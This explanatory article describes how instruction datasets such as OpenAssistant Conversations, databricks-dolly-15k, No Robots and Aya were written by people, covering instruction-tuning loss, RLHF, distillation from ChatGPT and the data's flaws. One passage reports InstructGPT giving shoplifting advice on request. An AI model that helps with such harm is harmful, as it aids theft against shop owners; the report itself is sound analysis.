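# Human-Written Instruction Datasets: OpenAssistant, Dolly and the Attempt to Train Assistants Without Copying ChatGPT

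## What is an instruction dataset, and why did people want one that did not come from ChatGPT?

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests, each paired with a reply that shows how an assistant should answer. Developers use these pairs to turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that can answer questions. One pair might be the question "What is the capital of California?" and the answer "Sacramento", and a dataset holds thousands or tens of thousands of such pairs. The replies can come from people or from another model. In 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had made assistants popular, many developers of open models took their replies from OpenAI's systems because that was quick and cheap. A few groups wrote theirs by hand. The best-known results are OpenAssistant Conversations, written by volunteers, and databricks-dolly-15k, written by employees of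 the software company Databricks.

Much of the motive was legal, because OpenAI's terms restricted what anyone could build from its models' output. But the hand-written datasets also bear on the scientific question of how much training it takes to make a language model behave well.

### What a base model does with a request

Developers start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, mostly from web pages. Given a request, it continues the text, and the most likely continuation is often not an answer. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's base model GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well continue with similar phrases. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples from an older open model. Asked for five science fiction books to read next, the model wrote a first-person confession about procrastination from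 someone who had read nothing all year. Asked for a short advertisement for a used Nikon camera, it wrote what looks like a muddled sales forum thread, including a plea for confirmation that the offer was a scam.

A base model that replies this way can often do the task but doesn't treat the request as something to answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 could do many of the tasks people set it if the prompt was clever enough, for instance if it opened with worked examples. Even without such help, GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code roughly half the time.

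### Instruction tuning and its loss

Instruction tuning supplies the habit. The developer goes on training the base model, now on requests and good replies. Each reply is a demonstration of how an assistant should answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, set out the usual procedure. They join request and reply into one sequence, with a marker where the user's turn begins, another where the assistant's begins, and a third where the reply ends. The model then predicts the sequence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training lowers this quantity, the loss:

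$$L = -\sum_{t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to token $t_j$ given all the tokens before it, and $Y$ is the set of tokens in the assistant's replies. The user's tokens affect the model's predictions, but the loss "masks" them, meaning that it doesn't count errors in predicting them. The training therefore teaches the model to write replies, not requests. In a longer conversation, the loss covers every reply, given all the turns before it.

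A case from Ouyang and colleagues shows what this does. The request was to make a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 simply went on with the recipe and gave the baking time. The human demonstration was a bare list of nine ingredients, beginning with zucchini, beef and onion. Suppose the demonstration stopped after those three, that each word were one token, and that commas did not count. With invented probabilities, and natural logarithms, the sum might look like this:

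| Token in the reply | Probability before tuning | Loss | Probability after tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zucchini | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| beef | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| onion | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end of reply | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 8.99 | | 0.77 |

The recipe is far longer than the list but adds nothing to either total. Most of the starting loss comes from the first token, where the model must either answer or continue the recipe, and the last, where it must stop. Even the untuned model can predict the rest of an ingredient list fairly well once the list has begun.

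The formula contains no term for helpfulness, truth or harm. A reply that declines a request counts the same as one that grants it. The model learns to do whatever the replies do, so its behavior depends heavily on who wrote them.

### The proprietary recipe began with human writing

OpenAI got its first example replies from people. In early 2022 it published the method behind InstructGPT, the line of models that led to ChatGPT. For the first of the method's three stages, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well candidates recognized and handled sensitive material. The contractors wrote the example replies, called demonstrations, and also most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. Of the 12,725 training prompts in this stage, 11,295 came from contractors and 1,430 from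 customers. The contractors wrote slightly fewer prompts than that count suggests, because the team made several training examples out of one instruction by varying the sample answers inside it. Most of the demonstrations were short, and half of those for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. OpenAI then tuned GPT-3 on the collection.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written replies for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs of a better and a worse reply, and a separate "reward model" was trained on these pairs to give each reply a score. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected reply and $\sigma$ converts their difference into a probability. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two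 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the correct order.

The third stage needed no new human labels. The tuned model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the tuned model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one version. Stages two and three make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

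The demonstrations accounted for a good part of the improvement, though not all of it. The contractors preferred the model from stage one to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt, and preferred the finished InstructGPT to both. At the largest size, they chose InstructGPT's reply over plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The first stage took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), one way to think of the whole process is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, a group without OpenAI's budget could hope to do the same to an open base model, provided it had the demonstrations.

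### Taking the replies from a stronger model

The quickest way to get demonstrations was to have a model that already behaved like an assistant write the replies. This is called distillation, and the resulting examples are distilled data. The model that writes the replies is usually stronger than the one being trained, and the training loss is the same as for human-written replies.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how little it cost to train an assistant on another model's output. In February 2023 Meta had given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of strong base models. The Alpaca team, at Stanford, started with 175 pairs of instructions and outputs that people had written for an earlier project, *Self-Instruct*. They used samples of these to prompt text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 series, which wrote similar new instructions and then replies to them.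 Wang and colleagues count 52,002 examples in the resulting dataset. OpenAI charged less than $500 for generating the data, and tuning the smallest LLaMA model on it took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Five of the students who had built Alpaca judged the answers, and the requests were simple with no follow-up, so the near-tie is weak evidence of equal ability, though better evidence of a similar style. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the short answers of text-davinci-003, which had generated Alpaca's training data.

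LMSYS released *Vicuna* at the end of March 2023. Its training data was about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. People had written the requests and ChatGPT had written the replies, and LMSYS computed the loss only on the replies. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model cost around $300. Vicuna gave much fuller answers than Alpaca, as its data would suggest. Wang and colleagues measured an average reply of 358 tokens in a reconstructed copy of the ShareGPT collection, against 65 in Alpaca's data. In an evaluation that LMSYS itself called "fun and non-scientific", GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score.

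### The clause in OpenAI's terms

The 14 March version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) assigned the models' output to users, who could sell or publish it, as long as they kept to the rest of the agreement. The agreement forbade them to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to pass output off as human work. The obstacle was therefore contractual, and rather vague, since the document did not define "compete". A university could argue that its research model competed with nobody, but a company that wanted to sell an assistant had a much harder case to make.

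OpenAI's terms were one of three reasons Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use of Alpaca. Meta had also licensed LLaMA for non-commercial purposes only, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. Databricks then avoided Meta's restriction by using a different base model. For the first Dolly, in March 2023, Conover and colleagues tuned GPT-J, a two-year-old open-source model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, on Alpaca's data in 30 minutes on one machine. The model, which had rambled about procrastination before tuning, now returned a numbered list of science fiction books, though it listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

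The base model was free for anyone to use, but the data still came from OpenAI. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, told SiliconANGLE that people asked above all whether they could use Dolly commercially, and that the answer was "unfortunately" no (*Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use*, 2023). SiliconANGLE listed Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All under the same limit. VentureBeat, which reported Ghodsi's complaint that such models were under "industrial capture", wrote only that the terms "purport to limit commercial use". A court might not enforce them, but a cautious company would not want to risk a lawsuit.

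The programmer Willison (2023) regretted that Databricks had reused data with legal restrictions, and doubted that a freely licensed replacement would take long. Less than three weeks later, Databricks released Dolly 2.0, tuned on its own employees' writing, and the OpenAssistant volunteers published their conversations at about the same time. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) still contain the clause, and its *Services Agreement* for business customers has a version with a "Permitted Exception".

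### The claim that these datasets might test

Based on their small model, Conover and colleagues suggested that much of the improvement in systems like ChatGPT "may owe to focused corpuses of instruction-following training data" more than to bigger or better base models. One could extend this idea to behavior and claim that generic tuning is enough to produce a cooperative assistant. Generic tuning means instruction tuning on everyday requests, with no training stage or data dedicated to safety. A cooperative assistant answers what was asked, politely and truthfully, and declines to help with serious harm.

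The two parts of that definition, being helpful and declining harm, can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues asked both GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 replied with similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT, which was better at following instructions, gave a paragraph of shoplifting advice. OpenAI acknowledged that models which follow instructions more faithfully may be easier to misuse, and that getting them to refuse reliably was still an open research problem.

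The example does not refute the claim. The researchers chose that prompt to show the behavior, and the contractors who produced the training data had been told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. Writers with different instructions, or none, might have taught the model something else. The disagreement is over what a model learns from a few thousand ordinary demonstrations. InstructGPT learned to follow requests in French and answer questions about code, although its tuning data contained very little of either, so what it learned clearly extends beyond the examples. If the demonstrations teach a model to do what the user says, it should help with shoplifting too. But base models have also been trained on a great deal of text in which decent, helpful people refuse bad requests. A model that learns to write as such a person would should refuse some requests,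 even though no demonstration contains a refusal.

We can't tell which of these is true by studying models trained on ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT had been through far more than generic tuning and refused many harmful requests, so a collection of its conversations probably contains refusals. If Vicuna declines to explain how to rob a shop, it may have worked out what a decent assistant would do, or it may be copying ChatGPT. If Vicuna complies, that is hardly more informative, because ChatGPT may have complied in similar cases, or the developers may have filtered its refusals out of the data. The claim about helpfulness is hard to test for the same reason, since a model trained on ChatGPT's replies also copies their courtesy and layout. To see what ordinary demonstrations do without ChatGPT's extra training behind them, we need replies that people wrote, and we need to know what those people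 were told to write.

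## How did volunteers write and check OpenAssistant Conversations?

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. The Decoder names four founders, Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann, and describes a team of over 20 developers and data and security experts, plus moderators. Hahn reported in *OpenAssistant* that the organization behind them was LAION, a German non-profit whose image datasets had made the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, recalled in the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023) that the founders worked from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and that the open-source world had no human-written data like OpenAI's. To collect some, they put up a website where anyone could write either side of a conversation.

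### From prompt to finished tree

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the volunteers' messages form "conversation trees". A tree starts from one opening prompt, which can get several replies, and each of those can get replies in turn. Any path down from the opening prompt is a thread, and it reads like an ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant. No volunteer had to write a whole thread, because the website split the work into single tasks, such as writing or judging one message. Volunteers either picked a task or took a random one. If someone left after ten minutes, the project could still use every task they had finished.

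The steps below follow one real tree that opens with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" Part of it appears in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*. The numbers are the ones Kilcher and colleagues list, but the team varied its settings during collection.

A prompt had to get through a review and a lottery before anyone answered it. Three people checked it for spam and breaches of the guidelines, and it needed a score of 0.6 to pass, which means at least two of the three votes if each reviewer simply voted for or against. People liked writing prompts and produced far more than the project could keep up with, so the lottery chose which ones would get replies. Up to 1,000 prompts per language could wait in the lottery, and the site stopped asking for new prompts when 100 trees were active.

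After the division question passed, volunteers added two assistant replies to its tree, both beginning with "The reason". A volunteer playing the user answered one with "Math is confusing" and brought up irrational numbers, and the next assistant reply explained what those are. The change of subject was welcome because the team wanted variety in user messages and set no strict quality standard for them.

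Three people also reviewed each reply, with the same threshold of 0.6. Besides checking for spam, reviewers could rate a message on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity, humor and politeness. They were asked for the full set of labels on every opening prompt and every assistant reply, but on only one in ten later user messages.

Each tree had a target of nine messages and a maximum depth of five. A message could have at most two replies, and the site collected one user message for each assistant reply. A regular nine-message tree would therefore have one prompt, two assistant replies, two user messages and four more assistant replies. Real trees were less regular, and the complete ones in the first release average 8.4 messages.

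Finally, volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message from best to worst. Once each reply had been ranked three times, the tree was complete and ready for export.

Replying as the assistant took the most effort and often required outside research, though many volunteers said they enjoyed it most. The guidelines required the assistant to stay polite even with rude users and to present only facts that credible sources could back up. If a user wanted its opinion, it had to give at least two common viewpoints and, if the user insisted, explain that by default it has no opinions. It was not allowed to give information that a language model would have no access to, such as the current weather. The guidelines also covered dangerous requests.

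Volunteers wrote replies in the role of a polite language model. Other volunteers judged how well they played this role, giving priority to factual accuracy and helpfulness. These reviewers were supposed to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. The guidelines called for concise replies, but a progress bar under the text box encouraged longer ones.

### Merging the rankings

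People often disagree about which reply is best, so the team needed a way to turn several rankings into one. It chose ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Kilcher and colleagues illustrate it with three replies, A, B and C. Two voters give the order A > B > C and one gives B > A > C. The method first breaks the rankings into pairs and counts the votes:

| Pair | Votes for | Votes against |
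|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3 | 0 |
| B over C | 3 | 0 |
| A over B | 2 | 1 |

It then goes through the pairs from strongest to weakest and draws an arrow from each winner to the loser. Here it draws $A \to C$ and $B \to C$, then $A \to B$. No arrow points to A, so the method ranks A first and removes A and its arrows from the graph. No remaining arrow points to B, so B comes next and the merged order is A > B > C.

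A simple count would have given the same answer. The method makes more difference when the majorities form a circle. Suppose three people vote A > B > C, two vote B > C > A and two vote C > A > B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. No order can match all three results. The method draws $A \to B$ and $B \to C$, then skips $C \to A$, the narrowest majority, because that arrow would close the circle. The result is again A > B > C.

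Such cases can't have come up often under the listed settings, because a prompt normally had only two competing replies, and the method is then just a majority vote among the three rankers.

### What the volunteers produced

Over 13,500 volunteers contributed to the first release, in April 2023, which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. But 52,159 of its 66,497 trees (78%) hold only an unanswered opening prompt. The team counted 10,968 trees as complete, with 92,365 messages. OpenAssistant also published a cleaned export for training, without spam and deleted messages, which has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages.

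Kilcher (2023), in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, advertised "over 600k human-generated data points", about four times the number of messages. This is close to the 625,000 tasks that volunteers had completed, most of which must have consisted of judging other people's messages.

The team labeled 8,576 messages in the first release as synthetic, and at least some of these came from its own early models. The sample record that OpenAssistant gives for its second release is one such reply, a story set in the winter of 2035. Three reviewers gave it an average quality score of 0.416 out of 1. People submitted the other 152,867 messages in the first release, though some of them may have pasted in text from ChatGPT.

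English and Spanish dominate the collection, and many other languages are barely present. Even in the larger second release, English and Spanish account for 69% of the messages in finished trees, while Swedish and Bengali have one message each. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

The range of subjects is much better. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted English prompts from seven collections into vectors, which lie close together when the prompts have similar meanings, and measured the average distance of each collection's prompts from their center. OpenAssistant's prompts scored 0.79, the same as the ShareGPT conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Databricks' Dolly data scored 0.75 and a set of business prompts 0.50. By this measure, the requests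 that volunteers invented for the OpenAssistant website were about as varied as the ones real ChatGPT users typed. The measure does not cover the quality of the replies.

### Points, moderators and the Trollboard

The site rewarded volunteers with points, giving more for an assistant reply than for a prompt. A large part of the reward came later, when other people judged the reply. The writer gained points if they ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. Leaderboards showed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time totals.

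Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Users far outnumbered moderators, and the Trollboard showed moderators whose messages to check first. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written. The software also removed any reply with more than four red flags, and it halted a tree if more than 25 people had declined to reply to a message in it.

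To see whether this worked, Kilcher and colleagues ran the messages through Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The 3,422 deleted messages in the sample had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, against 1.0% for the 71,359 that stayed, and the average scores for sexually explicit content were 1.39% and 0.18%. The process therefore tended to remove the nastier text, though these percentages are average scores, not the share of messages that were toxic. The average for deleted messages is still low because people deleted messages for many other reasons, including factual errors and poor grammar, and because deleting a message also removed all the replies below it. In the second release, a wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion.

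Detoxify can't detect false answers, so the project relied on volunteers to look things up. Most of the evidence on how well they did is their own opinion. In the team's survey of contributors, 59% agreed that the messages they had rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed.

The team announced the same survey on its Discord chat server, and 270 people answered, about 2% of all volunteers. Of these respondents, 89.1% were men, the median age was 26, and 111 had never contributed to a community project before. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting this way favored people who were active on Discord at the time and fluent in English, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the sampling probably doesn't fully explain the imbalance between men and women.

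The 13,500 volunteers also contributed very unequally. A few "power users" wrote a significant proportion of the messages, so the data reflect their habits and values more than anyone else's. Peer review does little to correct this because the reviewers and rankers came from the same community as the writers, and a majority vote can't remove a bias that most of the voters share. Review works better against trolls and careless mistakes, which other volunteers had good reason to reject.

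### Training models on the trees

At first, the team tuned two families of base models, Meta's LLaMA and the permissively licensed Pythia. It sampled threads from the trees for ordinary instruction tuning. Because the trees branch, one tree supplies several training conversations with the same beginning. The nine-message tree described above, for example, contains four complete threads.

Not every OpenAssistant model learned from the volunteers' writing alone. For a version of Falcon-40B, a larger open base model, Kilcher and colleagues give the following mixture:

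| Source of examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 29,899 | 34% |
| Vicuna | 16,963 | 19% |
| Dolly | 14,250 | 16% |
| Code Alpaca | 9,510 | 11% |
| Questions based on Wikipedia | 9,434 | 11% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 8,351 | 9% |

The Vicuna examples are conversations with ChatGPT, and an OpenAI model also wrote the replies in Code Alpaca. Together, the two datasets make up 30% of the mixture. A model with "OpenAssistant" in its name can therefore be trained partly on text written by other models, so its training recipe matters to anyone using its behavior as evidence about human writing.

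The project also attempted RLHF, its main reason for collecting rankings. The team followed OpenAI's method. It made its reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single score. It used some of the project's many unanswered prompts for the reinforcement learning.

This stage brought uneven gains. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was because OpenAssistant's volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers, while OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies written by models. OpenAssistant's reward model then had to score text written by a model. The two kinds of text probably have different faults. A hurried volunteer might leave typos or write only one line, and a reward model can learn to score such replies lower. A tuned language model seldom makes typos but may include made-up facts in fluent prose, and the rankings would contain few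 examples of that fault.

The explanation is plausible, but the amount of data may also have mattered. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine replies per prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs to compare, while the two replies that OpenAssistant's settings allowed yield one pair.

### The second release and the end of the project

On the day of the first release, the team's plans included more conversations, plugins to connect the assistant to other services, and a body of text for training a base model from scratch, according to Stanley (2023), one of its developers. LAION described the aim as an assistant that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card, look things up on the internet and work with other applications.

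Contributions fell sharply after April 2023. Volunteers had written about 1,900 messages a day between mid-January and the export of 12 April, but from then until November they added about 230 a day. The second release, OASST2, covers everything up to 5 November 2023 and contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees. Most of the later work went into existing trees, so the usable part of the dataset grew faster than the whole. According to OpenAssistant, the cleaned export held 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages, about 50% more messages than in April. Another 44,550 prompts were still waiting in the lottery.

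Kilcher had already announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed* (2023), the team called the project a success because other groups had trained models on its dataset, but it could no longer justify the overhead of infrastructure and moderation.

Some users were upset when the project ended. On its GitHub page, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita accused the leaders of falling silent and wasting the enthusiasm they had built up. One volunteer replied that funding such a project was hard and expensive, and that everyone involved had jobs and lives. A team member said that all the founders "had other obligations (jobs, companies, other projects)" and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over. Moderation and servers take the same effort whether 2,000 messages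 arrive in a day or 200, and the people who had done this work for free were busy elsewhere.

In his Super Data Science Podcast interview, published that November, Kilcher conceded that interest had faded. He considered the data the project's main success because "other people can train models too". LAION still directs visitors to the final dataset, which anyone can download.

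## How did Databricks employees and other paid or recruited writers produce their datasets?

Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 requests with replies in March and April 2023. The company released them on 12 April as databricks-dolly-15k, together with Dolly 2.0, a model tuned only on this dataset. The launch announcement, Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), gives the number of writers as more than 5,000, which would be the whole company, since it had about 5,000 employees. On the dataset's card (the page that documents it), Databricks wrote only "thousands". If all the employees took part, they wrote an average of three records each.

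### A company contest

Databricks ran the work as a contest. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, Ali Ghodsi said that management had "gamified" it, with incentives for submitting examples and for tweaking colleagues' examples.

Databricks took seven of its eight categories from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper: brainstorming, classification, text generation, summarization, information extraction, and open and closed question answering. Closed questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while open questions have no passage and may have no single right answer, like SiliconANGLE's example, "Why do people like comedy movies?" The eighth category was free-form. Employees also wrote love letters, poems and songs.

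Databricks let employees use Wikipedia for some of the categories, but no other website. It also told them not to use generative AI to write requests or replies. This ban was central to the project, because OpenAI's terms restricted using its models' output to train competing models. Databricks doesn't mention checking whether employees complied.

At first, each contributor wrote both the request and the reply. Halfway through, Databricks let contributors answer their colleagues' questions. They had to rephrase each question and were supposed to choose only those they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. That rule was sensible for accuracy, but both arrangements steered people away from questions they couldn't answer. The dataset therefore probably contains few replies that admit ignorance. OpenAssistant's reviewers were supposed to rank such replies above wrong answers.

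### What a record looks like

Each record has four fields. Argilla, which makes software for labeling data, uses this one in a tutorial:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "When did Virgin Australia start operating?" |
| Context | A passage about the airline, which mentions that it "commenced services on 31 August 2000 as Virgin Blue" |
| Response | A sentence that begins "Virgin Australia commenced services on 31" August |
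| Category | closed_qa |

The writer copied the verb and the date from the passage, which is reasonable for a closed question. The context field is empty for open questions. Each Dolly record is a single exchange, so the data contain no follow-up questions, unlike OpenAssistant's threads.

Records average about 820 characters, counting the request, passage and reply together. Replies range from a single character to about 26,000, according to *databricks dolly15k semantic complexity*, an annotated copy of the dataset.

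### Wrong answers, missing lists and copied text

Databricks said it had kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance", and added "Caveat emptor". It also warned on the model card that the data may contain typos and factual errors.

Such errors are easy to find. In *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, He, Garg and Mueller used a tool made by their company, Cleanlab, to give each reply a confidence score between 0 and 1, then looked at the replies with the lowest scores. One, which scored 0.008, gave Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil. Another said that Mario, born in 1960, was the oldest of the people named Liebers in a passage that also lists Matthias, born in 1958. A reply sorting mammals from reptiles put "snack" among the reptiles, and another listed four breeds of dog under both "birds"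 and "dogs".

In some records the text is in the wrong field. One request asks whether "these states" are in Eastern Time, Central Time or neither, but names no states. The reply is a list of states, starting with California and Oregon. He et al. suspect that part of the instruction ended up in the reply. A model trained on this record learns to continue the user's request, as base models already do, instead of answering it.

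Some of the records the tool flagged are not mistakes. He and colleagues changed the date on which "the world" celebrates Hindi Diwas from 10 January to 14 September, but 10 January is World Hindi Day, and 14 September is the day India celebrates the language. They also corrected the claim that Santos Dumont invented the airplane, which many Brazilians would defend. The tool flagged an obviously joking tirade against people who pour milk before cereal as toxic, and the phone number 123-456-7890 as personal information. Cleanlab sells the tool, and the article gives examples of bad records but no count, so readers can't tell how common they are.

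To make *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*, Argilla searched the Databricks dataset automatically for suspicious records and had people repair them, changing more than 400 records, or almost 3%. Many of the errors came from the word "context". Some employees thought it meant the source of their answer, so the passage they supplied was sometimes shorter than its own summary or didn't contain the answer. Others misunderstood summarization requests. For instance, they asked who Thomas Jefferson was, then supplied a very long passage and an equally long reply. Argilla expected that many problems remained, so 3% is a minimum estimate of the share of faulty records.

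Copying from Wikipedia also left footnote marks such as "[42]" in the text. Argilla removed them from 8,113 rows, but its edition includes the dataset in four languages, so the number of original records with such marks may be much lower. Databricks later removed the marks from its own file. In another correction, it deleted entries whose reply just repeated the instruction. Where the passage and the reply were identical, it dropped the passage and reclassified the record as an open question.

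*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade every record in the Databricks dataset from 0 to 5. Only 2,996 records, about 20%, scored 4.5 or more. The share was similar for Alpaca's data, which an OpenAI model had written, at 18%. A correct but curt answer could easily get a 4, and ChatGPT may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, so these results don't mean that 80% of the employees' replies were wrong.

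Still, the grades did help identify useful examples. Chen and colleagues tuned some LLaMA models on the 2,996 records and others on the whole dataset, and GPT-4 rated the answers of the models tuned on less data higher. GPT-4's ratings might share the biases of ChatGPT's grades, but at the 13-billion-parameter size, the model tuned on the smaller set also scored higher on four standard benchmarks than models tuned on the full dataset or on 3,000 randomly selected records. A large part of Dolly's data apparently did little to improve the models.

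Dolly's records came from a narrow group of writers, a bias that careful checking would not have removed. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the writers were mostly male employees of a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". They worked in 40 countries but wrote many of their questions as if for American readers. For *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that would make sense anywhere, and kept 200 of the 500 they took from Dolly. They rejected, for example, a question about why NFL football is called football when players mainly use their hands.

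### What Databricks reported about Dolly 2.0

For Dolly 2.0, Databricks fine-tuned Pythia-12B, EleutherAI's 12-billion-parameter base model. It also released two smaller versions, and it made the weights, training code and dataset public for commercial use. OSAI Index's *Dolly*, an entry in a catalog of how open AI models are, also links to the text EleutherAI used to train Pythia. Researchers can therefore inspect both the text used to train the base model and the data the employees added. This makes Dolly 2.0 a cleaner test of human-written data than the OpenAssistant models whose training mixtures included ChatGPT's replies.

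Databricks called the model's ability to follow instructions surprisingly good and uncharacteristic of its base model, but "not state-of-the-art". It also published scores on seven tests in which a model chooses between given answers:

| Test | Pythia-12B | Dolly 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| ARC, easy questions | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| ARC, hard questions | 34.6% | 38.8% |
| HellaSwag | 66.8% | 70.8% |
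| WinoGrande | 63.6% | 61.6% |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| BoolQ | 67.3% | 56.8% |

Training on the employees' data raised four scores and lowered three. The biggest change was a drop on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to not much better than chance. The geometric mean rose only from 0.560 to 0.568. These tests measure knowledge and common sense more than behavior, so the result fits the view that instruction tuning changes how a model replies without adding much to what it can do.

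The first Dolly, with half as many parameters, had a higher mean of 0.583, though its base model had scored about the same as Pythia-12B. Databricks suspected that the size and composition of the two tuning datasets explained the difference, but thought the question needed further study. The ranking is weak evidence of which model is better, because the gaps are small and the seven-billion-parameter version of Dolly 2.0 scored higher than the largest one.

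Databricks also listed what Dolly 2.0 was bad at, including programming, mathematics, dates, facts, humor, imitating a style and writing lists of a requested length. Unlike the first Dolly, it couldn't write a well-formatted letter. Some of these weaknesses may be due to the employees' records, but a base model of this size would have struggled with facts and mathematics no matter who wrote the examples.

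### No Robots

Later in 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released *No Robots*, a smaller collection modeled on OpenAI's demonstrations. It contains 10,000 examples, 500 of them set aside for testing, which the company credits to "skilled human annotators". Hugging Face left blank the parts of the dataset's card about who these people were and how they worked. We therefore don't know what instructions they had or whether anyone reviewed their replies, which makes the data harder to use as evidence about what a model learns from human writing.

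The contents are better documented. Almost half of the examples, 4,560, are requests for a piece of writing. Another 1,240 are open questions, 1,120 are brainstorming tasks, and 260 are closed questions. Most examples consist of a single request and reply, but 850 are chats.

In one of these chats, the opening instruction describes a timid chatbot called Bunny that stutters and is unsure of its answers. The user asks who founded Coca-Cola, and Bunny stammers that it "might be John Pemberton", which is correct. The writer had to work out how to make a factual answer sound timid and unsure. An example like this teaches a model to take on whatever personality the instruction describes, whereas OpenAssistant's guidelines described one polite assistant for every conversation.

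### Aya

Cohere For AI, the research community of the AI company Cohere, organized Aya, a year-long volunteer project to write instruction data for languages that other collections had neglected. Singh and colleagues report that English makes up 42.8% of OpenAssistant's data and about 2% of Aya's. The project registered 2,997 people in 119 countries, and the finished dataset has 204,114 pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages. Malagasy has the most pairs, with 14,597.

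Contributors could write a new pair, edit an existing one or rate an edit. New pairs went to other contributors for editing, and the edited pairs were then rated. A new pair earned two points and an edit up to three. Halfway through, the organizers added a quality score to the leaderboard, based on how others had rated each person's work.

Aya's organizers asked editors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and replies that volunteers had written for Aya grew by 40% on average during editing. Raters also tended to approve of longer prompt-and-reply pairs, though the correlation was weak (0.27). OpenAssistant had used a progress bar to encourage its writers to write longer replies. The replies in both datasets are therefore long partly because the organizers encouraged length.

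Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs in Aya from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of such pairs, and because the team kept every original, some pairs appear twice in slightly different words. The remaining 21,629, about 11%, began as examples from older datasets, many of them machine translations. The team included an edited pair if the editor had changed at least five characters in the prompt and reply combined. A person therefore worked on every pair, but may have corrected only a few words of machine-produced text in some of them.

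Some volunteers misunderstood the task, as some Databricks employees had. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, using a passage as the prompt and its continuation as the reply. Singh and colleagues point out that adding an instruction to complete the text would have fixed these prompts. Without one, the pairs train the model to continue text instead of answering.

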